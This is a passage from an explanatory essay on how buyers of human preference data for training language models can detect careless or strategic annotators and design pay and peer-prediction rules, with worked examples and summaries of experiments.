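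If these people were fully careful, δ was about 0.64. The buyer in the example would then need about 1,900 repeated pairs instead of 107, which is more than the annotator produces in the whole week. With only ten people, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The participants could also answer "about the same", so some may have moved to a tie instead of switching sides, and a forced choice might have given a higher rate. Still, δ would have to fall a long way to reach 0.1.

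The result could also mean that the participants weren't careful. A match rate of 68% determines only the product η(1 − δ), which is 0.36. Fully careful people with δ = 0.64 would produce that rate, and so would people with δ = 0.1 who judged only 40% of the pairs carefully. A buyer who wants to estimate η from repeated pairs first has to measure δ on similar comparisons, using people it already knows to be careful.

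The size of δ depends partly on why people disagree. If 73 people in 100 choose A over B, those 73 may always prefer A and the other 27 always prefer B. Careful annotators would then repeat their choices perfectly, and repeated pairs would be far better than expert checks. Alternatively, each person may waver and choose A 73% of the time. An annotator's second choice would then match her first only 61% of the time, as often as it would match a similar expert's, and repeated pairs would have no advantage except lower cost.

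Experiments on other kinds of judgment suggest that people agree with their own earlier answers more than with other people's, but still far from perfectly. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in text and later relabelled some of it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with themselves was 0.44 and their agreement with each other was about 0.32. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) offers more support for self-consistency checks. Annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order. Every second rating was within one point of the first, although agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.37. However, one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, and rating similarity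 is a different task from choosing the answer one prefers.

In the social-influence task, experts also agreed with themselves more than non-experts did (0.51 against 0.39). Consistency on repeated items therefore reflects skill as well as effort. Some changed answers may be improvements, since people can get better at a task between showings.

People sometimes rate the same exchange inconsistently because they have no preference about it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people in the PRISM dataset who had rated the same exchange more than once. One person had rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 57% of them the content gave people nothing to have a preference about.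 They also report that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks. A buyer should therefore avoid using trivial exchanges as repeats, or it may dismiss people for having no settled opinion about them.

Paying for consistency could also change the opinions in the data. In another dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, and that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent annotators may have had better-formed views, but the measure may also favour strict judges, careful or not, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A buyer who used it to decide whom to keep could exclude dissenters along with careless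 workers.

### The annotator who always picks the longer answer

The effort model treats careless choices as coin flips, so carelessness shows up as inconsistency. But a real annotator who wants to save time may instead follow a simple rule, such as always picking the longer answer. She can apply it at a glance and will make the same choice every time she sees the pair, so her self-consistency is 100%, higher than the 95% of the fully careful annotator in the example.

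Reversing the order of the two answers, as in the similarity experiment, catches someone who always clicks on the left but not someone who chooses by length. Ghafouri and colleagues point to a similarly hidden problem among careful annotators, who may consistently take "helpful" to mean "informative" when the buyer wanted something else.

An expert check has only a small chance of exposing an annotator who follows the length rule. Suppose the expert chooses the longer answer 60% of the time. An annotator who always chooses the longer answer then agrees with the expert on 60% of pairs, while a fully careful annotator with c̄ = 0.3 agrees on 65%. Telling them apart with a 5% error rate in each direction takes about 1,000 checks. If the expert chose the longer answer 65% of the time, the two annotators would agree with the expert equally often.

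Even a few such annotators can affect the reward model. If 10% of annotators always chose the longer answer and everyone else was indifferent to length, longer answers would win 55% of comparisons, and a fitted Bradley–Terry model would score them 0.2 higher. Evidence reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) indicates that RLHF can turn a slight skew like this into a large one, and that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets.

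The skew towards longer answers varies between datasets. In the data analysed for *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Lazy annotators may cause the skew, but people may also choose longer answers because those answers contain more of what they wanted.

A buyer can check whether annotators are simply picking the longer answer by counting how often each one does so. Someone who picks it in 100 pairs out of 100 is almost certainly not reading them. *BA-DPO* (2026) refines this approach with a training method that treats length bias as a property of annotators' labels and estimates how far each annotator departs from the average. But the buyer shouldn't demand an even split between longer and shorter choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which balancing the training data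 by length lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

The most direct test for an annotator who always chooses the longer answer is a pair in which the shorter one is clearly better. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on candidate pairs, found by searching 140,000 public votes on chatbot answers for cases in which one answer was at least 30% longer, had at least as much formatting, and lost. A buyer could ask several careful people to confirm each winner, since a single user's vote could be a mistake, and then hide the confirmed pairs among an annotator's ordinary work.

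### Hidden questions with known answers

Pairs like these are called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that good ones need near-certain answers and have to look like the rest of the work. If the answer is uncertain, the buyer can't tell a careless choice from an unusual opinion. If the annotator can recognise the golden questions, she can answer those carefully and skim everything else.

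They suggest finding suitable pairs by running a reward model over the unlabelled data and taking those where its predicted probability is furthest from one half. On most of six preference datasets, the model's predictions matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs with the most extreme probabilities. They recommend that human experts then vet the list, and that buyers use at least a few tens of golden questions, because annotators can game a small set more easily.

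The vetting matters because reward models are biased too. In tests for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models that predict human preferences favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. A model strongly biased towards length would be most confident about pairs in which the longer answer won. An annotator who always picked the longer answer would then get full marks on golden questions selected by that confidence.

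Golden questions with near-certain answers may also fail to catch annotators who skim. In the coin-flipping model, someone who takes care over half her items gets about a quarter of the golden questions wrong, however obvious they are. But a real skimmer may notice an obvious winner and miss only subtle differences. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe an alternative model that captures this by multiplying the Bradley–Terry gap between two answers by the annotator's effort. At half effort, she behaves as if every gap were half as wide. On a golden question that careful people answer correctly 99.99% of the time, she would still be right 99% of the time. On a pair that careful people split 73 to 27, her chance of choosing the favourite would fall to 62%. Under this model, she would pass almost any test made of obvious pairs while doing poor work on the close ones.

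Liu, Cai and colleagues tested golden questions on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific. Each annotator chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs of answers to risky requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border. Two of the pairs were golden questions. For 45 annotators, these looked like the rest. For the other 45, an added sentence identified each golden question as an attention check and gave the answer to select. Everyone received a base payment, and anyone who got both golden questions right earned a bonus of half that amount.

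The researchers then looked at accuracy on the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like an ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated better annotators from worse ones more sharply. One likely reason is that annotators sometimes had to choose the wrong answer to follow the instructions. In one pair, they were told to select the reply that explained how to make an ex-partner feel bad on social media. An annotator who compared the replies carefully for safety but overlooked the instruction would have failed.

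The evidence for this advantage is weak, though. With 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, chance could easily produce a four-point difference between the gaps. Both groups could earn the bonus, so measuring its effect on care would require a third group with no bonus.

Two golden questions are also too few to judge an individual. If careful annotators get each one right 95% of the time, 10% of them will fail at least one. An annotator who flips a coin on a fifth of the items will pass both 74% of the time, and one who flips a coin on every item will pass both 25% of the time. Distinguishing η = 0.8 from η = 1 takes about 107 golden questions by the earlier formula, the same as the number of repeated pairs needed when δ is 0.1.

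### Turning the results into pay

Economists judge a pay scheme against the first-best, the outcome the buyer could achieve if it could see η directly. The buyer would then pay the annotator just enough to cover her effort and match what she could get elsewhere, and would ask for more care until the extra pay needed exceeded the value added to the data. In practice, the buyer sees only the results of n checks, and the annotator chooses whatever η suits her under the scheme. The second-best is the best outcome the buyer can achieve under those conditions.

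In Liu, Wang and colleagues' model, the buyer falls short of the first-best because annotators are risk-averse. An annotator who cared only about her average earnings wouldn't mind if luck decided much of her pay, so the buyer could reach the first-best with a single check and high enough stakes. Most people want extra pay to accept that risk, and noisier checks increase it.

Suppose an annotator judges a batch of 100 comparisons, and judging each one carefully takes effort she values at $2. Under linear pay, her earnings rise in proportion to the share of checks she passes. For care to be worthwhile, she must expect to earn at least $200 more by judging every comparison carefully than by flipping a coin each time. With repeated pairs and δ = 0.1, care raises her expected agreement from 50% to 95%, so the buyer must pay at least $4.44 per percentage point. With expert checks and c̄ = 0.3,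 care raises it only from 50% to 65%, so the buyer must pay at least $13.33 per point. If the buyer checks 20 items per batch, luck alone will typically make a careful annotator's pay vary by about $22 from batch to batch with repeated pairs, and by about $142 with expert checks.

A simpler option is a binary contract, which pays the annotator a fixed bonus if she reaches a pass mark and only her base pay if she doesn't. Prolific participants in the golden-question experiment worked under one. But an annotator who is comfortably above the mark has almost no reason to stay that far above it. Say the buyer repeats 100 pairs, δ is 0.1 and the pass mark is 86 matches. An annotator who is careful on every item is almost certain to pass. If she is careful on 95% of them, she still passes more than 99% of the time, and at 90% she passes about 95% of the time. The first cuts in effort barely reduce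 her chance of earning the bonus, so she keeps cutting until the growing risk of losing it outweighs the time she saves.

More checks don't stop this drift. With 1,000 repeats and a pass mark of 860, an annotator who is careful on 85% of items passes about 99% of the time, up from about 81% with 100 repeats. More accurate measurement lets her safely work closer to the pass mark. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the same happens with a broad class of checks, including golden questions. The buyer can raise the pass mark towards the effort it wants, but some careful annotators will then miss the bonus through bad luck, and the buyer will have to pay annotators for bearing that risk.

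In the latest version of their paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues prove how quickly the buyer's loss relative to the first-best shrinks as it adds checks:

- with a binary bonus, in proportion to 1/√(I × n × log n)
- with linear pay, in proportion to 1/(I × n)

No other pay scheme can improve on the linear rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to a quarter under linear pay, but only to a little under half with a binary bonus. (If annotators could choose only between a few fixed levels of effort, the loss from a binary bonus would shrink much faster, because small cuts in effort would be impossible.)

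The Fisher information, I, measures how sharply the result of each check responds to effort. It equals c²/(1 − c²η*²), where η* is the first-best effort and c is c̄ for expert checks or 1 − δ for repeated pairs. If η* is 0.9, I is about 2.4 for repeated pairs with δ = 0.1 and about 0.1 for expert checks with c̄ = 0.3. A buyer using linear pay would then need about 24 times as many expert checks as repeated pairs to get the same loss. If δ is 0.64, as the three-day experiment suggests, the buyer would need only about one and a half times as many.

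These rates describe what happens when n is large, and they leave out constants that could matter to a buyer who can afford only 20 checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared the schemes in simulations, where linear pay did better than a binary bonus and repeated pairs generally did better than expert checks. The simulated annotators were careless only by flipping coins, the one kind of carelessness in the model. Under the linear scheme in the example, a real annotator who always picked the longer answer would give the same answer to every repeated pair and earn about $22 more per batch than a fully careful colleague. A buyer who ties pay to consistency therefore also needs golden questions in which the shorter answer is better, with enough pay tied to them to make that shortcut unprofitable.

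## Can payments make people report what they really think?

Golden questions can't stop a careful annotator from hiding her real opinion, because they only check pairs with a known winner, and the buyer most wants her opinion on pairs without one. Economists have therefore designed payment rules, known as peer prediction, that compare her report with other people's. These rules are meant to make honesty her best-paid choice as long as everyone else is honest too. Honesty by everyone would then be a Nash equilibrium, or just an equilibrium, which is a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only her own behaviour.

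### Why paying for agreement rewards guessing

The simplest rule would pay two annotators $1 each whenever they make the same choice. In the pair from earlier, 73% of people prefer A. An annotator who prefers B, but knows how people usually choose, earns 73 cents on average by reporting A and 27 cents by reporting B. If everyone reasons this way, all the reports favour A, and the reward model's training data doesn't show that 27% of people prefer B.

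Someone who is paid for agreeing with others may be tempted to hide her opinion even if she doesn't know what they said. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or poor. Customers have a good experience 85% of the time if the product is good and 45% of the time if it is poor. A customer who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably poor, but there is still a 54% chance that the next customer's experience will be good. If she is paid for agreeing with the next customer, she is more likely to be paid if she reports a good experience.

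### Treating a report as a forecast

Miller and colleagues' solution is to treat each report as a forecast of the next one. The buyer works out how likely each possible next report is, given what the customer said, and pays her according to the probability of the report that actually comes:

pay = constant + ln P(next report | her report)

With a constant of $1.24, which keeps every payment from being negative, the example gives these payments:

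| Her report | Next customer reports "good" | Next customer reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | $0.90 | $0.00 |
| "Bad" | $0.62 | $0.48 |

A customer with a bad experience now expects 55 cents if she reports it honestly and 48 cents if she lies. After a good experience, she expects 64 cents for honesty and 58 cents for lying. The differences are small because one person's experience is only weak evidence of what the next person's will be. The buyer can increase the differences by scaling up all the payments, which also gives people a reason to put effort into forming an opinion.

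The buyer needs to know the probabilities in the example, and customers need to have the same beliefs. Honest reporting is one equilibrium, but everyone always reporting "good" is another, and it pays each person 90 cents, compared with an average of 61 cents when everyone is honest.

### Answers that are more common than people expect

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the buyer to know these probabilities. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k scores

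ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x is the share of people who gave an answer, y is the geometric mean of people's predictions of that share, and p is her own prediction. The sum covers all possible answers. The first term rewards her for giving an answer that is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. The second term penalises her for inaccurate predictions, and α sets the size of the penalty.

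A minority answer can score higher on the first term than the majority answer. If 27% of people choose B but the average prediction was 20%, choosing B scores 0.30. Choosing A scores −0.09, because 73% chose it and the average prediction was 80%.

People have a reason to be honest because their own opinions affect what they expect of others. In the product example, a customer who had a bad experience thinks there is a 46% chance that the next customer will have one too, while a customer who had a good experience puts the chance of a bad one at 29%. Each therefore expects her own answer to be more common than the average person predicts.

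Prelec's main result assumes a very large number of respondents. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which adapts the truth serum to train language models, the incentive to be honest can fail with three respondents. Prelec also found that honesty's advantage shrinks towards zero when everyone already knows how common each answer is, or when people give the same answer for different reasons. The second condition is likely in preference comparisons. For example, someone who preferred the answer about South Africa's president for its caution learns little about how many people preferred it for its length.

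### Paying only for agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, ask annotators only for their answers. They pay two annotators for agreeing on a shared item, but subtract the agreement that would be expected if their answers were unrelated:

expected pay = P(agree on a shared item) − [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

where a and b are the shares of items on which each annotator chooses A. The buyer estimates these from other items that the two judged separately.

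Suppose two honest annotators each choose A on 70% of items and agree on 80% of the items they share. Chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so each earns 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22 per item on average. If both always answer A, their actual and chance agreement are both 1, so they earn nothing. An annotator who always answers A while her partner is honest also earns nothing on average, because their actual and chance agreement are both 0.7.

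The rule rewards effort as well as honesty. An annotator who flips a coin on half her items while her partner stays careful earns 0.11 points per item instead of 0.22. If careful reading costs her $2 of time per item, as in the earlier example, the buyer needs to pay at least $9.09 per point to make the effort worthwhile.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. But their model assumes that an annotator who makes no effort knows nothing about the item, whereas real annotators can see without effort which answer is longer. If both annotators follow a cue that favours A half the time, such as length, they always agree, while chance agreement is 0.50. Each therefore earns 0.50, more than twice what they would earn by working honestly.

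An annotator has little reason to abandon such a shortcut by herself. If honest annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time, someone who is honest while her partner always chooses the longer answer earns only 0.10. Someone who switches to the shortcut while her partner stays honest also earns 0.10, so honesty is stable too once both annotators practice it. However, they earn more and do less work when both use the shortcut.

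Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that if there is any chance that an annotator's partner is someone the buyer trusts to be careful and honest, careful honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium. But when annotators share a cue, a small chance is not enough. In the example, honesty would pay better than following length only if annotators expected a trusted partner on at least 77% of items, even if reading carefully took no effort. A buyer with that many trusted judgments would have little need for peer prediction.

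### A rule for preference comparisons

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule treats items as interchangeable, but comparisons are often connected. If people prefer A to C and C to B, they probably prefer A to B. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses these connections to set payments.

Take three answers to the same prompt. Maya compares A with B, Tom compares C with B, and Ines compares C with A. Record each choice as s = 1 if the person prefers the first answer named and −1 otherwise. Maya's pay is

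s_Maya × s_Tom − s_Maya × s_Ines

So she gets a bonus for agreeing with Tom and a penalty for agreeing with Ines. If she chooses A, she earns 2 when the others' choices put the answers in the order A, C, B, and loses 2 when they put them in the order B, C, A. Otherwise she earns 0. (Adding 2 to every payment prevents losses.)

If A and B have the Bradley–Terry scores from earlier, 1.2 and 0.2, and C scores 0.7, then C beats B 62% of the time and beats A 38% of the time. Choosing A earns Maya 0.49 on average, and choosing B loses her 0.49. She doesn't know the scores, but if she prefers A, she has reason to think that A is better and that other people's choices will reflect this.

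Chen and colleagues assume strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if more than half of people prefer A to B, and more than half prefer B to C, then the majority preferring A to C is larger than either of the other two. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition. Chen and colleagues also assume that all the answers look equally promising before anyone reads them, and that everyone's judgments come from the same distribution.

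Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, because anyone who misreports while everyone else is honest expects to earn less. It also pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one where everyone reports the opposite of what they think, which pays the same. If everyone ignores what they see, the average pay is zero. Chen and colleagues also prove that no essentially different payment based on the three reports would make honesty best in every case of this kind.

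Each person needs to judge only one pair, but the buyer also needs the connecting comparisons. In Chen and colleagues' construction, these can raise the total to as many as six times the number of comparisons originally planned.

Annotators who always choose the longer answer are a problem here too, because their choices produce a perfectly consistent order. They would earn 0.67 on average, the most the rule can pay, while honest annotators would earn less because they sometimes disagree. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that annotators can base their reports only on their own preferences.

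Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. Over 75% of them would have received positive pay for reporting their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Chen and colleagues had chosen women of similar age and background who spent more than five minutes on their rankings, partly to avoid large violations of transitivity, but they report that the rule also worked with less selective groups. Nobody earned money under the rule, and the test compared honest answers only with random ones. Someone who knew the most popular ranking could have earned at least as much by submitting it instead of her own.

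### Experiments with people

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people are honest under an earlier form of peer prediction. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk to play a game in which children collect sweets from one of two types of house. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give out gummy bears the rest of the time. In each round, players privately received a sweet and told a clown which kind they had. The clown paid them according to how their claims compared with each other. Players earned $1 plus their average pay per round, and saw a summary of the other players' claims after each round.

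The researchers ran about 100 games under each of four peer-prediction rules, with three or four players and 20 or 30 rounds per game. Another 411 people played alone for a flat payment.

| Payment rule | Expected pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that settled on coordinated claims | Players honest throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match one player; M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% (all M&M's) | 15% |
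| Match one player; both pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% (all gummy bears) | 32% honest at the start |
| Compare with three players; unanimity unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% | 20% |
| Compare with three players; unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | 16% |
| Flat payment | $0.90 | $0.90 | – | 67% |

Players coordinated without talking to each other. Under the two simpler rules, everyone ended up honest in at most about 5% of games. The two more elaborate rules largely prevented coordination, but players didn't settle on honesty in any of those games. Under the rule that made unanimity unstable, more than half the players used a strategy close to random guessing.

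Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty is the easiest choice under flat pay, while a complicated payment table encourages people to look for a better strategy. But the flat-pay group also played alone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payment rule. The experiment also tested honesty but not care, because seeing the sweet took no effort. Annotators who never see each other's answers would find it harder to coordinate, unless they share an obvious cue such as length.

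Tests of the truth serum have had mixed results. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared incentive schemes, including one that told workers about the truth serum. Workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating their peers' answers. The researchers could measure accuracy because the task was to analyse a website's content, but better answers don't show that workers had become more honest. Thinking about how others would answer may have made them look more closely.

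In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked questions for which they knew how honest answers should be distributed overall. The truth serum brought people's answers closer to that distribution. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices under the truth serum than in a control group. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports that a related bonus, the peer truth serum, corrected biases shared by many workers and raised accuracy by up to 80%.

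Other results are less encouraging. *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022) found no significant difference between answers given under the truth serum and answers given without an incentive, although the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also found weak evidence that asking people to predict others' answers changes their own. In a further experiment with 877 people, participants under the truth serum agreed less with socially undesirable statements than those with an ordinary incentive. If people were hiding such views, more honest answers should have shown more agreement.

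None of these experiments paid people to compare answers from AI models. Much of the recent work doesn't test payments on people. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) extends peer prediction to full rankings, but its tests use simulations and the sushi data. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models.

### Annotators who don't understand the rule

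Miller and colleagues point out that people don't have to do the calculations themselves, but only have to trust that the buyer does them correctly and that others are honest. They cite an experiment in which people learned, with training and feedback, that honesty paid best under this kind of scoring. An annotator paid weekly for hundreds of comparisons may never get enough feedback to learn that.

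Understanding the rule doesn't guarantee honesty either. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, people had to pass a quiz on the rules before they could play, and 79% of those who tried it passed. Many of them then worked out how to earn more by coordinating.

An annotator who understands the payment rule can still have a reason to lie if enough other annotators don't understand it. In the product example, if more than about 40% of customers click at random and the buyer doesn't adjust the payments, someone who had a good experience earns more by reporting a bad one. Reporting "good" pays well only if the next report is also "good", and random clicking makes that less likely. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, by contrast, partners who click at random reduce everyone's average pay but don't make lying more profitable than honesty.

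Most of these guarantees apply to a person's average score, so they hold if pay rises in proportion to the score. But buyers often prefer to pay a bonus to everyone above a pass mark, or only to the highest scorers. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), which studied people's views of fairness, paid a $5 "Honesty bonus" to the 10% of participants with the best truth-serum scores. Someone competing for such a bonus may choose a risky answer that could score very well over an honest one with a higher average score.

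Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, propose a stricter standard, which requires honesty to give at least as good a chance of reaching any given target score as any other strategy. No existing rule met this standard without strong assumptions. They designed a rule that does so for questions with two possible answers.

### What happens to people with unusual tastes?

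Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can penalise people for sincerely disagreeing. Suppose an annotator chooses A on 70% of items, as her colleagues do, but has different tastes and agrees with them on only half the items they share. The rule subtracts the 58% agreement expected by chance, so she averages −0.08 points per item. At $9.09 per point, she loses 73 cents per item, while her colleagues earn $2. If she can predict their choices well enough to agree with them 80% of the time, she can also earn $2 by reporting her predictions instead of her opinions. If she won't do that, she may quit. In both cases, the data will look more unanimous.

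Dasgupta and Ghosh designed their rule for questions with a right answer, such as whether an image is pornographic, where persistent disagreement is more likely to be a mistake. Chen and colleagues designed theirs for preferences, but it also treats disagreement as random variation around a common ranking. They consider this assumption reasonable for the quality of language models' answers, but less so for polarised subjects such as politics. They give the example of a phone buyer who wants the latest technology. If her pay depends on comparisons made by two people who care more about price and ease of use, she may earn more by misreporting her preferences.

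The problem is more serious for some prompts than for others. When annotators disagree about which summary leaves out an important fact, they can often settle the matter by rereading the text. When they disagree about whether a reply to a grieving person is warm or intrusive, they may have different tastes. An annotator who has seen many such pairs may know that her tastes are unusual, in which case she has no reason to treat her own preference as the best guide to other people's.

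The truth serum penalizes minority opinions less because it rewards opinions that are more common than people expect, even if few people hold them. But a minority opinion loses points when people overestimate how common it is. If 27% of people choose B and the average prediction was 35%, choosing B scores −0.26. An annotator who knows that people overestimate B's support would score higher by reporting A.

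Another option is to compare people's answers with those of others like them. Chen and colleagues adapted their rule to social networks, paying a bonus for agreeing with a friend and subtracting a penalty for agreeing with someone who isn't. They tested it on records from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, 32% of whom listened to Lady Gaga. Truthfully reporting whether they listened to her would have earned users 0.37 on average, while answering at random would have earned almost nothing. To use this approach for preference comparisons, a buyer would need to know which annotators have similar tastes before relying on their answers.

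## What happens when people giving feedback care how the model turns out?

The payment rules in the last section assume that annotators care only about their earnings, but some people who supply feedback also care what the model learns. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours, as Treiman, Ho and Kool recount in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023). People with better motives can distort feedback too. A teacher who wants models to stop writing pupils' essays might mark down every reply that contains a finished essay, even when she thinks it is the better reply.

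### Exaggeration is different from laziness

A lazy annotator gives careless feedback and doesn't mind how it changes the model. An annotator who wants to steer the model reads both responses carefully and knows which she prefers, but she reports whatever will move the model closer to what she wants.

Suppose five people say how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10. They want settings of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and the developer uses the mean, 5.4. If the person who wants 7 reports 10, the mean rises to 6, closer to what she wants. The median, the middle report, stays at 5.

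The others may work this out too. The person who wants 6 then also reports 10, the person who wants 4 reports 0, and the two who want 5 each report 2.5 to bring the mean back to 5. Nobody can then gain by changing their own report. The resulting setting is reasonable even though all five reports are false.

If the developer uses the median, none of them has a reason to lie. The person who wants 7 is already above the middle, so reporting 10 changes nothing. The person who wants 4 could move the median only by reporting more than 5, which would push it further from 4. The disadvantage is that the median doesn't reflect how far people are from the middle. If the fifth person really did want 10, the developer would still choose 5.

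An annotator comparing two answers can't report 10 instead of 7, but she can exaggerate her preference by picking the same answer more consistently than she honestly would. Suppose ten annotators would each honestly pick A 73% of the time, as in the earlier example. If one of them always picks A instead, the recorded share rises to 76% and the fitted gap between the answers rises from 1 to 1.14.

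The checks described earlier would not catch a rater who is trying to steer the model. She gives the same answer whenever a pair is repeated, and she has no reason to lie on golden questions, which have obvious winners. She would therefore earn any bonus for passing these checks in full. But one person has little influence in a large project, so steering makes most sense for people who supply much of the feedback on a topic or can organise others.

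### How standard training counts the votes

How much an annotator can gain by steering depends on how training combines people's choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

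People can manipulate a Borda count. Suppose three of five annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. Everyone agrees that C is the worst. If the two who prefer B pretend that C is better than A, B wins:

| Average share of comparisons won | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Two claim that C beats A | 60% | 70% | 20% |

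Siththaranjan and colleagues took the incentive to misreport from voting theory and did not test whether annotators act on it. To act on it, the two annotators would need to know that A is B's closest rival. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how their choices are combined. A contractor working through a queue of pairs has little chance to learn that. Misreporting also requires a third answer, because with only two, an annotator does best to vote for the one she prefers.

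Some people have a good reason to want more influence than a Borda count gives them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, find the information a slight nuisance and lose 1 point each when it is shown, while the rest gain 20 points each. Showing it gains users 3.2 points each on average, but they would vote against it by 80 to 20.

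Comparisons don't show how much anyone cares, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons. If low-income students found a way to exaggerate how much they cared, their feedback would be less honest, but a chatbot trained on it might be more useful.

### What strategyproof training requires

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether developers could train a model in a way that leaves no reason to misreport. In their setting, k annotators each judge n pairs. Annotator i values an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a personal weight:

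r_i(answer) = θ_i1 × feature 1 + θ_i2 × feature 2 + …

An honest annotator makes Bradley–Terry choices based on her real weights. A strategic one chooses as if she had other weights. Let J_i be the average value that annotator i gets from the trained model, according to her real weights. Training is strategyproof if

expected J_i when she is honest ≥ expected J_i when she misreports

for every annotator, every possible misreport and every set of choices the others might make. This is a stronger guarantee than peer prediction offers, since honesty there pays best only if other people are honest too.

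Existing methods don't meet this standard. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, one annotator, here called Ana, cares only about detail, and the other, Ben, cares only about caution. Answer A has 0.5 points of each quality, and answer B has 0.75 points of detail and no caution. A method that maximises the annotators' total value chooses A, which is worth 1 point in total, over B, which is worth 0.75, and Ana gets 0.5. If she pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes detail, A appears to be worth nothing to her, so its total drops to 0.5. The method then chooses B, and she gets 0.75.

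The same pretence works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to protect whoever benefits least from the model. Suppose Ben now gives equal weight to each quality, so he values A at 0.5 and B at 0.375. If both people are honest, the method chooses A, because the worse-off of the two gets 0.5 from A and at most 0.375 from B. If Ana claims that A is worth nothing to her, she appears to be the one who benefits least from it, and the method chooses B.

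In the worst case, one strategic annotator can do far more damage than this. Suppose answer A is worth almost 1 point in total to ten annotators and nothing to an eleventh. Answer B is full of rhymes, which nobody cares about, and is worth 0.01 points to the eleventh annotator and nothing to the others. If she claims the strongest preference for rhymes that the method allows, B wins. She gains 0.01 points, and the total value falls by about 99%.

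In the example, one person who claims to care at the maximum strength can outweigh the other ten because each of them cares only a tenth as much. She could not outweigh them if they also cared at full strength.

### The price of ruling out manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a strategyproof method must sometimes produce very poor results. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting rules that involve no chance. If such a rule can produce at least three different winners and no voter can gain by lying, a single voter decides every result.

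To apply the theorem, the researchers turn an election into a training problem. There is one prompt, with one possible answer for each candidate. Every answer has a feature of its own, so an annotator's weights can produce any ranking. Each annotator values her favourite answer at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1 and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it would have to follow a single annotator, the dictator. (It could also escape the theorem by only ever choosing between the same two answers, but that fails badly when nobody likes either.)

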